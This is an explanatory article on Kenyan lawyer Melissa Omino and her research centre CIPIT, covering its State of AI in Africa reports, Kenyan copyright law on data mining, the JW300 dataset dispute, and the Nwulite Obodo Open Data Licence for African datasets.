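# Melissa Omino on AI governance, data and intellectual property law in Africa

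## Melissa Omino, CIPIT and the State of AI in Africa reports

Melissa Omino is a Kenyan lawyer who specialises in intellectual property law, which covers copyright, patents and similar rights. She directs a research centre at Nairobi's Strathmore University, the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT). CIPIT has mapped AI systems in Africa, studied how copyright applies to the data they rely on, and followed the rules African governments are writing for AI and data. Much of this is team work. Omino is an author of some of the texts and principal investigator on others, and in at least one the writers only thank her for guidance.

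Omino took her first law degree and her doctorate at the University of Fort Hare and a master's at Stellenbosch University, both in South Africa, according to Open AIR, a research network on African innovation. Her CIPIT staff profile, *Dr. Melissa Omino*, gives the field of her doctorate as intellectual property and trade law and lists her as an Advocate of the High Court of Kenya. She researches the intellectual property clauses in trade agreements that Global South countries negotiate. A state that signs such clauses gives up some of its freedom to write its own copyright and patent law. She has worked on the US-Kenya Free Trade Agreement and on "evergreening", in which drug makers extend patent protection by making small changes to an existing medicine.

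Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used family of copyright licences, says in its profile *Melissa Omino* that she has served on the advisory boards of several African and global projects involving both AI and intellectual property, including a national AI strategy process in a country the profile does not name. She also led the intellectual property advice to a global funder of AI research in Africa.

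The same profile describes Omino's research direction as using "an African lens and a Human Rights lens". It doesn't define either phrase, but it links them to CIPIT's mapping of AI applications in Africa, a first step towards finding out what makes AI African and which problems it is supposed to solve there. A report by a team that Omino led comes closest to defining the African lens when it calls for an African view of AI that "centres local needs, cultures, and sovereignty". This suggests that the lens means asking whether a system suits the people who will use it and whether they had any say in it. The human rights lens is clearest in how her colleagues treat surveillance. They want any state monitoring to be lawful, necessary and proportionate.

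### The centre and its vocabulary

In *COSAA 2025* (2025), the programme of its conference on the state of AI in Africa, CIPIT describes itself as an evidence-based research and training centre for intellectual property and information technology, with a particular interest in what the two fields add to African law and human rights. Creative Commons names CIPIT's funding partners as Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), the Hewlett and Ford Foundations, and Open AIR. At the June 2025 conference, Omino launched an East African AI policy hub together with a deputy vice-chancellor of Strathmore and an IDRC programme officer.

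Three terms are useful for reading the centre's work on AI, especially the 2025 report. A dataset is a collection of data arranged for a purpose, such as training an AI system. Natural language processing (NLP) means building computer systems that handle human language, for example to translate it or transcribe speech. Data sovereignty is the claim that a country or community should control the data that originates with it.

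### Who wrote the reports, and how

CIPIT has published two editions of its overview, *The State of AI in Africa Report 2023* (2023) and *The State of AI in Africa Report* (2025). Both cover what AI exists on the continent and which problems people there use it for. Both divide the subject into data, innovation and infrastructure, practical use (in agriculture, health, law and the creative industries), and responsible AI.

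The 2023 report's acknowledgements credit a team under the research fellow Valerie Kutima and thank Omino and Angeline Wairegi, as management, for guidance and support. Omino was the principal investigator for the 2025 report, with Florence Ogonjo as research fellow and a group of research assistants and interns. Three members of the 2023 team, including Ogonjo, also worked on the 2025 report.

Neither edition has a foreword signed by Omino. The 2025 conference programme lists her opening remarks and a panel she moderated with people who had helped draft Kenya's national AI strategy, but does not include the text of either. There is thus no statement in her own name on the reports' findings, and those described below are the centre's.

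The 2025 edition is based on desk research. CIPIT drew on government publications, national strategies, academic literature, reports by development organisations and news coverage, and compared the results with 2023. The team calls this a systematic review of secondary sources, though it gives no search terms or rule for which projects to include.

The method behind the 2023 edition is less clear. CIPIT's *The State of AI in Africa*, a policy brief drawn from it, attributes the findings to "a survey on the current AI landscape in Africa". "Survey" almost certainly means a review of what others had published rather than a questionnaire, because the report has no section on method and mentions no respondents, sample or list of questions. The report grew out of a conference that CIPIT held in 2023. Its evidence consists of footnotes to books, news stories, company websites and United Nations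 documents, together with an online dashboard that displays a sample of AI applications. The footnotes cite one questionnaire, an assessment of African countries' AI needs, but UNESCO ran it.

### What the reports found

In 2023 CIPIT reported that more than 2,400 AI organisations were operating in Africa, with most development in agriculture, health, financial technology and education. Togo used AI to distribute social funds, and about 28,000 cassava farmers in Kenya had benefited from Nuru, a tool that diagnoses crop disease. The team also listed ominous uses, including autonomous weapons in Libya and facial recognition in Zimbabwe. It judged that AI was not yet widely adopted, except in eight countries, and attributed this largely to a lack of data. Organisations in less digitised economies produce less data, so African users import algorithms that foreign developers trained on foreign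 populations, and these may fail to recognise the people they are now used on.

Two years on, CIPIT wrote of a continent moving from consumption to creation. The regional picture is very uneven, though, and the regions differ in who does the pushing as well as in how far they have come:

- In East Africa, Kenya leads, mostly through farming tools. One early-warning app takes crop photographs from 1,500 smallholders in two counties, combines them with satellite images and sends back advice. Rwanda's strength is policy, while in Uganda universities drive the work.
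- North African states steer AI themselves. Morocco used it to analyse satellite imagery and coordinate relief after the 2023 Al Haouz earthquake.
- South Africa combines university research with large corporate deals, among them a 2024 partnership of the telecoms company MTN with China Telecom and Huawei.
- Nigeria has more than 400 AI-related start-ups, the most in West Africa. Ghana has made a speciality of open data and local languages.
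- Central Africa lags, held back by poor power supply, weak connectivity and political instability.

The entry for Central Africa deserves some caution. The team's only worked example there is Cameroon, based on a series of AI events at a university in Yaoundé in April 2025. The region does have power shortages and poor connections, but a Nairobi team working from mostly English documents would probably find less in a largely French-speaking region even if more were happening there.

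According to the 2025 report, global technology companies pay mainly for infrastructure, development grants go to universities and research, and venture capital backs start-ups. African governments contribute chiefly by writing strategies and attracting foreign investors. Most of the projects aimed at skills and infrastructure gaps originate with African start-ups, research hubs and universities, but the funding comes largely from outside the continent. An IDRC grant, for example, paid for CIPIT's own 2023 report.

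The sector chapters list dozens of AI products, often presented as a response to shortages. In health, the team cites a shortage of 2.4 million doctors and nurses in sub-Saharan Africa, which has 1.3% of the world's health workers and a quarter of its disease burden. That shortage makes tools that read X-rays or answer pregnant women's text messages look attractive. There is less evidence that they improve health, and the report seldom goes beyond describing what a tool is designed to do. Where it gives a result, the source may have ties to the seller. For example, it reports that farmers who borrow through Kenya's Apollo Agriculture, which uses AI to assess their credit, get yields about 2.5 times the national average, citing a mobile-industry blog post of "insights from" the company. The law chapter is more sceptical of AI. It recounts *Mavundla*, a South African case of January 2025 in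 which the court rebuked lawyers for citing judgments that did not exist, possibly invented by a chatbot.

### Kencorpus, a dataset up close

The most solid example in the 2025 edition is Kencorpus, a collection of text and speech in three languages spoken in Kenya (Swahili, Dholuo and Luhya). It holds 4,442 texts with about 5.6 million words, and 1,152 recordings totalling about 177 hours. Researchers at Maseno University, the University of Nairobi and Africa Nazarene University built it, not Omino or CIPIT (Wanjawa, Wanzare and colleagues, 2022, *Kencorpus*).

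The team sent researchers to communities, schools, media houses and publishers to gather material. Swahili has more than 150 million speakers, but developers still have little data to train models on, and there was almost none for Dholuo and Luhya. Luhya posed a further problem because it has about seventeen dialects. The team had the resources to cover three, which it chose partly for their number of speakers and partly because researchers could reach the area easily.

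Raw text is of limited use for training, so annotators marked the part of speech of 50,000 words of Dholuo and 93,000 of Luhya. Others translated 13,400 sentences from those two languages into Swahili, and wrote 7,537 questions with answers about 1,445 Swahili texts. The group then tested whether the data was good enough to use. A Swahili speech-to-text system got 18.87% of words wrong, and a question-answering system gave exactly the right answer 80% of the time. Wanjawa and colleagues present both as proofs of concept. They also report problems with poor sources, laborious cleaning, a short timetable, and a pandemic that kept researchers from travelling.

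CIPIT's figures for Kencorpus match those in the paper. Its statement that the collection has been "instrumental in advancing Kenyan local languages" goes further than the paper, since two prototypes show that the data works but are little evidence of who has used it since.

### What changed between the editions

Because the 2025 team set out to track progress since 2023, the two reports invite a side-by-side reading. Some of the numbers permit one.

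| Measure | 2023 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| AI organisations in Africa | More than 2,400 | No new total |
| Countries with a national AI strategy | Egypt, Mauritius and Rwanda | 16 |
| Countries with data protection laws | 33 in one chapter, 35 in another | 40 |
| Operating data centres | No count | More than 140 |
| The "3%" in legal technology | Legal technology's share of the legal market | AI's share of legal technology |

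The growth in strategies is the clearest change, and it fits a shift in the reports' concerns. The 2023 team wrote at length about privacy and surveillance, and complained that most AI in Africa operated without regulation. The 2025 team complained about weak enforcement and slow implementation. Data sovereignty, hardly a theme in the first edition, had become a central one. The 2025 team reports the fear that foreign companies will exploit African datasets stored on foreign-owned cloud servers, and treats new data centres as part of the remedy. It is optimistic about open government data, but notes that Kenya's open data portal, a pioneer on the continent in 2011, had fallen inactive for lack of money and institutional support. The state was planning to revive it.

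The reports do not show whether there is more AI in Africa than in 2023. The figure of 2,400 organisations has no footnote, and the second team repeats it without a new count.

### Checking the claims

Several statements in the 2025 edition are poorly supported by their sources. In the most striking case, CIPIT writes that Egypt has advanced its health care "by deploying" AI-driven electronic records built on a medical language model called Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, and speaks of better outcomes in public hospitals. The footnote gives the wrong title and author, but links to a paper by Alorbany, Sheta and colleagues (2025), computer scientists at an Egyptian university. *AI-Driven Electronic Health Records System for Enhancing Patient Data Management* describes a proposed system.

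In their design, the language model summarises a patient's history, answers a doctor's questions about it and drafts a report, while a separate image model looks for pneumonia on X-rays. The group scored the summaries with two standard measures that compare a machine's text with a reference text. The summaries captured most of the essential medical details but needed to be more concise and coherent. Alorbany and colleagues conclude that the system could help Egyptian health care after further work. They also report that only 314 hospitals in Egypt had electronic records of any kind by October 2024, and that public hospitals were behind private ones. CIPIT presented this student-scale prototype as a national achievement, although the paper documents a national shortage of electronic records.

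The report's claims about money are not much better sourced. Its statement that African technology companies were raising more than $2 billion a year "by 2025" rests on a newspaper article from May 2022. It treats the $1 billion data centre that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned in Kenya as one of the most significant AI investments in the region, citing news stories from 22 May 2024, the day of the announcement. Those stories are evidence of a plan, but they cannot show that anyone had built anything by the time CIPIT wrote, a year later.

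Other errors arose as figures passed from one edition to the next. The 2023 team wrote that 45% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had *mobile phones* in 2018, and that many of the phones were too old for advanced apps. The 2025 team quotes this as 45% *smartphone* penetration, which implies much better access. The 3% in the last row of the table also seems to be a single statistic whose meaning changed, though both versions could be true. The 2023 footnote for it leads back to the American Bar Association's rules of conduct. Even the reference for the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, a project in which Omino took part, points to the user agreement of Noodl, an unrelated software product.

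This happens when a small team compiles hundreds of items from documents and cannot visit the hospitals, and it doesn't suggest bad faith. Press releases and abstracts describe plans in the present tense, and desk research tends to repeat them that way. The reports are most useful as a directory of names and projects that a reader can follow up, and as a record of which governments had published what. Their claims about deployment and impact need a second source.

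### What CIPIT recommends

In its 2023 recommendations, CIPIT urged governments to set limits on surveillance, invest in skills and infrastructure, and create better conditions for start-ups. It also told African states to stop "copying and pasting techniques from the Global North". The accompanying brief was more practical, recommending that anyone who collects data for AI obtain explicit consent and publish a privacy policy free of legal jargon.

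By 2025 CIPIT was making seven recommendations, several of them aimed at identifiable parties. It wants states to carry out the African Union's data policy framework and to include AI in general development planning, so that spending on it serves aims such as irrigation or disease surveillance. It says regulators should have the power to audit AI that public bodies use, especially in policing, education and health care, and that affected communities should have a say in the design. CIPIT favours smaller regional data centres that run on solar, wind or geothermal power, because a few urban hubs would leave out rural areas. It also asks governments to fund affordable broadband and to work with volunteer groups such as Masakhane, a pan-African network for natural language processing research, to bring AI into school and university curricula.

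These proposals mostly hold up despite the errors in the evidence. For example, the fact that 37% of Africans were online in 2023 is enough to support the argument for rural broadband without the Egyptian hospital example. But the list doesn't rank the proposals or give their costs, so it wouldn't help a government that could fund only one decide which to choose.

In the recommendation closest to Omino's own field, CIPIT asks governments to fund national statistics offices, research institutions and holders of indigenous knowledge to produce datasets that reflect African languages, cultures and environments, so that developers do not have to rely on data collected to suit foreign priorities. It wants this data to be open to all "where appropriate", to help local innovators, and it wants the communities behind the data to keep their rights in it. These aims can conflict, because if a start-up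 in Kisumu can download a speech collection for free, so can a company in California with far more computing power to exploit it. The 2025 team sees standard open licences as part of the problem and suggests the Nwulite Obodo licence as a remedy. But only someone with the right to license material can set terms for its use, and it is often unclear who has that right for stories, broadcasts and recorded speech.

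## Copyright, ownership and African language data

For many African languages, one of the few large collections of translated text online comes from the Jehovah's Witnesses, who publish religious material in hundreds of languages. In 2019 Agić and Vulić extracted these texts from the Witnesses' website to make a dataset called JW300. It holds an average of about 100,000 sentences per language, each matched with the same sentence in another language. Translation systems learn from such pairs. Masakhane, the African language research network, used JW300 to train early translation models, including English to Zulu and English to Yoruba.

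As the work grew, Masakhane asked CIPIT for legal advice, according to Teresa Hackett of Electronic Information for Libraries (EIFL), an organisation that lobbies for copyright rules favourable to research. CIPIT found a notice on the Witnesses' website that prohibited text and data mining, the use of computers to extract information from large amounts of material. It then asked for permission on Masakhane's behalf, and the Witnesses gave what Kathleen Siminyu, an AI researcher at Masakhane, called "a blatant no".

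*Masakhane*, a case study of the affair, dates CIPIT's legal check to 2023. The check probably happened earlier, since *Multilingual Open Text Release 1* (2022) already describes JW300 as unavailable because its distributors lacked the copyright holders' permission. Masakhane stopped using the dataset, though the models it had trained on it still exist. African researchers put more effort into gathering their own material, as the Kencorpus team did.

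Openly licensed text is not an easy substitute. *Open but Incompatible* (van Gassen, 2026) audited the licences of more than twenty families of African language datasets. One was labelled as free to reuse, but its own download page contradicted the label. Others had a "no derivatives" clause, which forbids splitting the text into words and annotating it, both ordinary first steps in language research. In a collection of Congolese radio, 402 of the 405 source links were dead.

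Omino spoke at a conference in Pretoria in January 2023 on whether Masakhane could have used JW300 without permission, according to the programme, American University Washington College of Law's *A Right to Research in Africa?* Hackett reports that she said it depends on the jurisdiction, since "copyright exceptions vary from country to country". These exceptions allow some uses of a protected work without the owner's permission. A researcher in the United States might rely on a broad exception, while Kenya's is narrower and Ghana has none for research.

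### Where mining involves copying

CIPIT examines Kenya's legal position most fully in *The Right to Research and Copyright Law in Kenya* (Koros, Kitili and colleagues, 2023), a study paid for by EIFL. Omino edited it with her CIPIT colleague Angeline Wairegi, so its conclusions are the team's rather than Omino's own. The study divides data mining into four steps, most of which can involve copying.

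| Step | What the researcher does | Copyright risk |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Searches for relevant documents | A database query can create a temporary copy |
| Convert | Scans or reformats the documents so that a computer can read them | Usually creates complete, lasting copies |
| Extract | Pulls out structured data, such as matched sentences | Copies passages into a new database |
| Analyse | Looks for patterns, tests a hypothesis or trains a model | Little new copying, but the team often keeps the texts and may share them |

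The risk is greatest at the second step and at publication, if the team releases its database for others to check or reuse. Some scholars argue that mining needs no exception. They say that a computer processing a text is only reading it, and that copyright has never given owners control over reading. This argument is a reasonable defence of the temporary copies but a weaker defence of JW300, because its makers put the texts themselves online for others to download.

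### What Kenya's Copyright Act allows

Kenya's Copyright Act gives the owner of a work control over copying, translating, adapting, distributing and broadcasting it. The Act makes an exception for "fair dealing" for four purposes: scientific research, private use, criticism or review, and the reporting of current events. The user must acknowledge the author. The exception allows researchers to use a work in many ways, but only for these four purposes, and the Act defines neither "fair" nor "scientific research". Koros and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the exception covers data mining.

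Sean Flynn, a copyright scholar at American University in Washington, is more optimistic. In *PIJIP's Right to Research in International Copyright Project Hosts Conferences* (2023), he writes that most African copyright laws allow at least some research uses of whole works, so many of the methods African researchers use need no permission. The two readings are closer than they look, because Flynn describes what the statutes can be read to allow, whereas CIPIT had to advise a volunteer network that would carry the risk if a judge disagreed.

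The main Kenyan precedent concerns television. In 2013 three free-to-air broadcasters complained that digital companies were retransmitting their channels without permission. Broadcasting regulations required the companies to retransmit them. The Supreme Court ruled for the companies in 2014, treating the retransmission as fair dealing. Since the Copyright Act doesn't define "fair", the judges borrowed six factors from the Supreme Court of Canada: the purpose of the use, its character, the amount taken, the available alternatives, the nature of the work and the effect of the use on the work.

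Relaying a whole television channel is hard to describe as research, private use, criticism or news reporting. The Kenyan scholar Victor Nzomo, whose analysis Koros and colleagues discuss, concluded that the court had quietly moved Kenya towards American "fair use", in which judges weigh fairness without a fixed list of permitted purposes. Nzomo thought the ruling bound the lower courts but conflicted with the wording of the Act and with Kenya's treaty obligations. A researcher who relied on the ruling would risk a later court narrowing it.

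No court has applied the six factors to JW300. Masakhane's purpose was research, it had few alternatives, and its use seems to have little effect on texts that anyone can read for free. But mining copies whole texts, and the public dataset gave other people complete copies. A Kenyan judge might well accept training a model on a private copy but object to publishing the dataset.

Fair dealing might not have been enough, because the Witnesses' website terms also prohibited mining. The *Masakhane* case study calls this a contract override, where terms of use prohibit what a copyright exception would allow. European Union law prevents such overrides for research organisations, which may mine for scientific purposes regardless of the terms. It is less clear that such terms bind someone who downloaded JW300 from a third-party site and never agreed to them.

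### The survey and the proposed reforms

Koros and colleagues also surveyed 34 data scientists, developers and researchers, whom they chose for their work in the field rather than at random. Only six knew about the fair dealing exception. Among those who did not use it, 28% had bought or licensed their data. Others used publicly accessible online data or their employer's records, and some did not know whether copyright applied to their data. Twenty-nine of the 34 said researchers should be free to copy works for non-commercial analysis if they credited the owner. Yet when asked how copyright law could promote research, most respondents favoured more protection for owners.

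The sample is too small to say how common any of these views are in Kenya, as the team acknowledges. It is still decent evidence that people who mine data for a living often don't know the rule they depend on. The team recommends that Parliament:

- put the words "such as" before the list of permitted purposes, so that it is no longer closed
- write the six fairness factors into the Act
- define "scientific research", either as non-commercial research or in the broad terms that Kenya's national research commission uses, which include marketing surveys and opinion polls
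- add a specific exception for mining, as Singapore and Japan have done

The team also wants guidance from the Kenya Copyright Board, which would be quicker than legislation, and international guidelines from the World Intellectual Property Organization.

The choice of definition matters more than the study suggests. If "scientific research" means non-commercial research, an exception would not cover a Nairobi start-up building a paid speech service. The commission's definition might cover the start-up, along with much larger foreign companies. Japan and Singapore both allow commercial mining, which goes well beyond what the 29 respondents had endorsed. The recommendations also do not address contract terms. Unless a new exception overrode those as well, the notice on the Witnesses' website could still restrict researchers.

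Kenya has proposed new laws since 2023, but the research exception appears to stand as the team described it. The Copyright Board invited comments on a Copyright and Related Rights Bill, 2026, and EIFL responded in March (EIFL, *Kenya and Zambia consult on copyright*, 2026). A separate intellectual property bill was still a proposal in September, when Mwangi (2026) described it for businesses in *Kenya's Proposed Intellectual Property Bill, 2026*. Nigeria adopted a more flexible fair dealing rule in March 2023. South Africa's fair use clause, which Koros and colleagues cited as an example for Kenya, was still only proposed when Okorie (2025) examined it in *The fair dealing/fair use landscape for artificial intelligence innovation and computational research*. Chijioke Okorie, a law researcher at the University of Pretoria, argues that scientists at public institutions in South Africa and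 Nigeria need no licence to use material held by public bodies such as state broadcasters.

### Language communities and data communities

In the JW300 dispute, only the publisher, and not the people who speak the languages, had a right to refuse. Omino discussed the speakers' position in June 2025, when she joined a panel by video at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a United Nations meeting on internet policy. The live captions, IGF's *New Data Governance Models for African NLP Ecosystems* (2025), contain many errors, such as "CIPIC" for CIPIT, but her argument can still be followed.

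Omino distinguished between the language community, which has preserved a language and often suffered for it, and the data community, the African developers who turn that language into datasets. She wanted a balance between these two groups and the people who use the data. But she put the language community first when she discussed benefits, "because that is where the benefits should flow".

Omino argues that a community needs more than a consent form because consent doesn't give it control over how its data is used afterwards. "Ownership and consent are two completely different things," she said. Conventional data sharing treats communities as "sources rather than partners". A speaker gives permission once and the developer decides everything that follows, whereas an owner can keep setting terms. Omino therefore wants the law to recognise communities as "collective data stewards with inherent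 rights". Developers would have to consult the community before signing up individuals, and the community could veto harmful uses or take its data elsewhere. Anyone who profited from the data would owe the community a benefit. She said these ideas came from consultations with community members, most of whom were less interested in royalties than in something lasting that everyone could use.

She also argued that local companies have little reason to invest in language data that is "open and free-for-all", because "the market will thoroughly thrash them". *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright* (Okorie and Marivate, 2024) describes how open data can affect speakers too. Volunteers contributed their voices free of charge to a project on languages of Uganda, Tanzania and Kenya, and the project released the data under a licence that permits commercial use. A company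 can now build a product on those recordings and sell it to the volunteers.

On the same panel, Elikplim Sabblah, who advises a German-funded AI programme in Ghana, argued instead that datasets and models should be open to everyone because proverbs and stories have no individual owner in African culture. Omino and Sabblah agree that the material is shared but differ over how far the sharing extends. A custom of sharing among neighbours doesn't obviously determine what an overseas technology company may take.

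### What could a language community own?

Omino's proposal would need new law, because copyright gives a language community very little. Copyright protects particular works, such as a novel, a recorded sermon or the compilation of a dataset. It does not protect a language such as Dholuo, which has no identifiable author and whose words and grammar any speaker may use. When researchers record and arrange speech, the copyright will usually belong to them or their employer, and so to the data community.

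In *The Cannibalization of Culture*, Dugeri gives an example that is much older than AI. The collector Laura Boulton recorded songs in Africa in 1929 and eventually gathered about thirty thousand recordings from around the world. She licensed them to commercial labels without getting the necessary rights from the Indigenous contributors, and earned money from them until 1986.

A more promising basis is Kenya's Protection of Traditional Knowledge and Cultural Expressions Act of 2016, which Omino relied on in a talk in April 2026. According to CIPIT's summary of the talk, *AI, IP and Indigenous Knowledge in Kenya* (2026), the Act protects indigenous knowledge as property, and anyone who wants to use it must obtain prior informed consent and share the benefits fairly. A community could plausibly invoke the Act for its ritual songs or herbal remedies, but ordinary speech is a much harder case.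 Some of Kencorpus came from media houses, for example, and a Swahili news item would be difficult to classify as traditional knowledge.

It is also unclear who would exercise the right. A small community with recognised elders could perhaps give or refuse consent, but Swahili speakers are spread over several countries, and even Luhya speakers are divided among many dialects. Any body that claimed to speak for all the speakers of either language would have rivals.

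The remaining way to control the use of language data is through contracts and licences, such as the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence. Whoever holds the recordings can release them on conditions, much as the Jehovah's Witnesses set conditions for their website. This creates a problem for CIPIT, because a copyright exception broad enough to let Masakhane mine JW300 against its owner's wishes could also let a foreign company mine a community's recordings against the community's wishes. Limiting the exception to non-commercial research would remove much of the conflict but would exclude African start-ups. Omino did not address this problem at the forum.

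### Using AI to curate indigenous knowledge

Wairegi and Omino wrote a chapter in 2023 about using AI to curate indigenous knowledge in Kenya. Omino returned to the subject in her April 2026 talk at a conference organised by the National Museums of Kenya. She mainly asked whether the possibility of curating and preserving such knowledge with AI is reason enough to do it.

People pass on much of this knowledge by word of mouth, so it can disappear when they die. Software could help, because it can transcribe and index recordings far faster than an archivist. But Omino, in CIPIT's summary, distinguishes curating knowledge from preserving it, and says that capturing data does not make the knowledge safe. Deshni Govender, another speaker on the IGF panel, said that the meaning of oral knowledge depends partly on tone, who is telling the story and the occasion, most of which a transcript loses.

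Omino also holds that consent must be layered. Someone who agrees to a recording has not agreed to its publication, to the training of a model on it, or to a commercial product. This is a sound principle for sacred or medicinal knowledge, where publication cannot be undone. But if archivists must go back to the community for each new use, some recordings will go unused, and the people who could have given consent may no longer be alive. According to CIPIT, Omino sees the issue as how to govern the use of AI, and does not reject it.

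### Generative AI

Kenya's Copyright Tribunal ruled that content produced by generative AI needs meaningful human creativity to qualify for copyright, according to Techweez's *Kenyan Tribunal Rules AI-Generated Works Need Human Input for Copyright* (2026). A picture produced with no real human contribution therefore has no copyright owner, unless a higher court disagrees. A person who uses AI as a tool can still be an author, and *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property Law in Kenya* (2026) reports that most Kenyan artists and inventors use it that way. Most disputes will therefore be about how much prompting or editing counts as "meaningful". Omino does not appear to have taken a public position on who owns AI output. CIPIT's 2023 study doesn't answer the question either, because it is about the material that goes into AI systems.

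The law is less settled on whether developers need permission to train on creative works. Training, like other data mining, requires copying. A university team could argue that it is doing scientific research, but a company selling a song generator would struggle to fit its copying within any of the four purposes in the Act. Under the present wording, commercial training in Kenya on protected songs or novels therefore probably needs permission. Kenyan copyright has much less force when the copying takes place abroad.

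CIPIT's publications take somewhat different positions on whether using copyrighted work as data should require permission. The 2023 study favours exceptions that would make permission unnecessary, at least for research. CIPIT's blog post *Ethical AI Development in Kenya* discusses a lawsuit by Indian book publishers against OpenAI under the heading of unethical data sourcing. The two are compatible if research is firmly separated from commercial use, but the study does not make that separation.

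Omino's remarks on AI training concern communities and datasets rather than individual novelists or musicians. She has called for separate consent to train, and she told the IGF panel about a new Creative Commons scheme that lets the people in charge of a dataset state how they want AI developers to use it. She sits on the Creative Commons board. These stated preferences are weaker than a requirement to ask permission, and a developer who ignored them might face no legal penalty.

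Omino argued that African governments and investors should pay for language models as well as data collection, quoting the keynote speaker at CIPIT's 2025 conference, who said "no one will save us". In her view, those who fund the work can set the terms on which others use the data.

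## The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) is a ready-made licence for sharing datasets about or from African people, languages, cultures, resources or environments. Users in rich countries owe the dataset's provider a payment or some other benefit, but users in developing countries do not. Omino translates the name as building or raising the community.

In a February 2025 talk, *Licensing African Datasets to ensure support for Research and AI*, Omino traced the idea to the loss of JW300, after which African developers began recording speakers themselves. Recording is expensive, and many funders required the developers to release the results under CC0, a Creative Commons tool for giving up all rights in a work as far as the law allows. Developers who accept CC0 cannot refuse anyone permission to use the data, as the Jehovah's Witnesses could with JW300.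 Omino said that better-equipped companies abroad then build tools from the data faster and sell them to African governments, leaving African developers "relegated to being data collectors".

Chijioke Okorie, the Pretoria law researcher, was principal investigator of the project that produced the licence, and Omino was co-investigator. They worked with colleagues at CIPIT, at Okorie's Data Science Law Lab and at Data Science for Social Impact, a computer science group at Pretoria that includes Vukosi Marivate. The partners launched the licence at a workshop in Dakar on 6 September 2024, according to CIPIT's project web page, *NOODL*.

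*Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) makes the fullest case for the licence. Okorie had the idea for the article and produced the manuscript, which Omino helped to refine. Omino endorses the argument as co-author, but most of the wording is probably Okorie's. The Mozilla Foundation and Meta helped to fund the work. As a US company, Meta would owe a benefit for using data shared under the licence.

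### The case against equal terms

A standard open licence lets anyone use a work or dataset on the same preset terms. The Creative Commons licences are the best known. Okorie and Omino accept that such licences are simple and legally clear, but they object that a dataset is worth more to a user who already has computers, money and staff, so the same permission produces very unequal results.

They illustrate this with a composite story, based on conversations with African researchers and developers between 2019 and 2024. Four friends (a maker of Setswana videos, a linguist, a translator and a data scientist with a start-up) spend months building an annotated text collection in 20 African languages. Their funder releases it under CC0. A global technology company soon uses it to build a commercial translation tool that local schools, start-ups and the contributors themselves cannot afford.

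The story shows how the harm could happen, but not how often it does. It also depends on the price. CC0 didn't stop the four friends from building a cheaper tool with the same data, since copying data doesn't use it up. They lost the race to a richer competitor, and a licence that slows that competitor down would help them only if they could then build something themselves.

Okorie and Omino find a legal parallel in *Blind SA*, a 2022 judgment of South Africa's Constitutional Court. Copyright law required everyone to get the owner's authorisation to use a book, which caused particular hardship to people with visual and print disabilities, who needed accessible copies. The court held that the law could not treat all readers as if they were "similarly situated", and that fairness sometimes requires more favourable treatment for some. Okorie and Omino apply this reasoning to datasets, arguing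 that an open licence should take account of what its users are able to do with the data.

The parallel answers the objection that unequal terms are unfair by definition, but it shows little more than that. The court was applying a constitutional ban on discrimination to legislation, and a private dataset owner has no such duty to favour poorer users. The remedies also differ, because blind readers needed the law to lift a burden from them, whereas NOODL puts a new burden on richer users and helps African developers indirectly, by weakening their competition or bringing in resources.

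### What the licence provides

CIPIT sets out the licence's terms in *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*. The licence gives recipients in developing countries a royalty-free, irrevocable right to use, modify and share the dataset within developing countries. It does not cover patents or trademarks. The provider offers the data as is, with no promise that it is accurate.

The main conditions are:

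- **Attribution.** Everyone who shares the data must keep the credits and copyright notices that the provider supplied.
- **Share-alike.** Anyone who shares an adapted version must do so under NOODL or a compatible licence with similar terms. A recipient in a developing country who wants to send data to a richer country must first verify where the other party is.
- **Benefit-sharing.** Users outside developing countries must give the provider a payment or other benefit before they use the data. Okorie and Omino suggest money, access to computers, other resources or an equal part in the work.
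- **Termination.** A user who breaks the terms loses the licence but gets it back by correcting the breach within 30 days.

The share-alike duty may not cover the most valuable product. It applies to adapted material, which CIPIT describes as material modified in a way that requires the provider's permission. A corrected set of transcripts clearly qualifies, but it is much less clear that a speech recognition model trained on them does. If it doesn't, a developer could keep the model private. The benefit duty is broader because it applies to any use of the data by someone in a rich country.

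Accounts of the licence conflict on whether an African company may sell its product at home. Okorie and Omino write that users in or from Africa and developing nations may make commercial use of the data only outside those regions, and so cannot sell to their own communities. Omino gave a different impression in her 2025 talk, where she described three tiers: African developers get the data on CC0 terms, a user in a country such as Brazil gets it under a Creative Commons licence, and a multi-million-dollar technology company has to negotiate.

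The licence's own terms appear to contain no ban on local sales. Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL*, an assessment for the European think tank Open Future, found no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. The benefit duty separates the two groups. CIPIT does mention the ban, but it cites an explanatory leaflet for it, whereas it cites numbered sections of the licence for the grant and the conditions. A ban would also defeat the licence's purpose, since it would stop the start-up in the composite story from serving its own market. An African company can therefore probably sell at home without paying, though it would be wise to get the provider's agreement in writing while the drafters' own article says otherwise.

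Omino's three tiers are also a loose description. African users must give credit and share alike, which CC0 would not require, and the licence divides users by country rather than by their own wealth. A small charity in Canada therefore owes a benefit, while a very large company in India does not.

### An invented example

Suppose a group in Kisumu releases a collection of Dholuo speech. A local start-up wants to use it to sell a voice service to fish traders, a university in Nairobi wants to correct the transcripts and publish them, and a US company wants to add Dholuo to its paid assistant. The table shows what each would owe if the group released the collection under NOODL, under CC0, or under a Creative Commons licence that requires credit and forbids commercial use.

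| User | CC0 | Non-commercial licence | NOODL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kisumu start-up | Nothing | Separate permission, probably for a fee | Credit; any adapted dataset it shares must stay under NOODL |
| Nairobi university | Nothing | Credit | Credit; the corrected transcripts must stay under NOODL, with a location check before they go to a richer country |
| US company | Nothing | Separate permission, probably for a fee | Credit and an agreed benefit before use; any adapted dataset it shares must stay under NOODL |

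The non-commercial licence and NOODL have much the same effect on the US company, because it has to negotiate under both. The start-up gains most from NOODL, because it can begin selling without asking anyone. The university is slightly worse off under NOODL than under the non-commercial licence, because it could not simply post its transcripts for anyone to download, and a partner laboratory in Boston would owe a benefit even for unpaid academic work.

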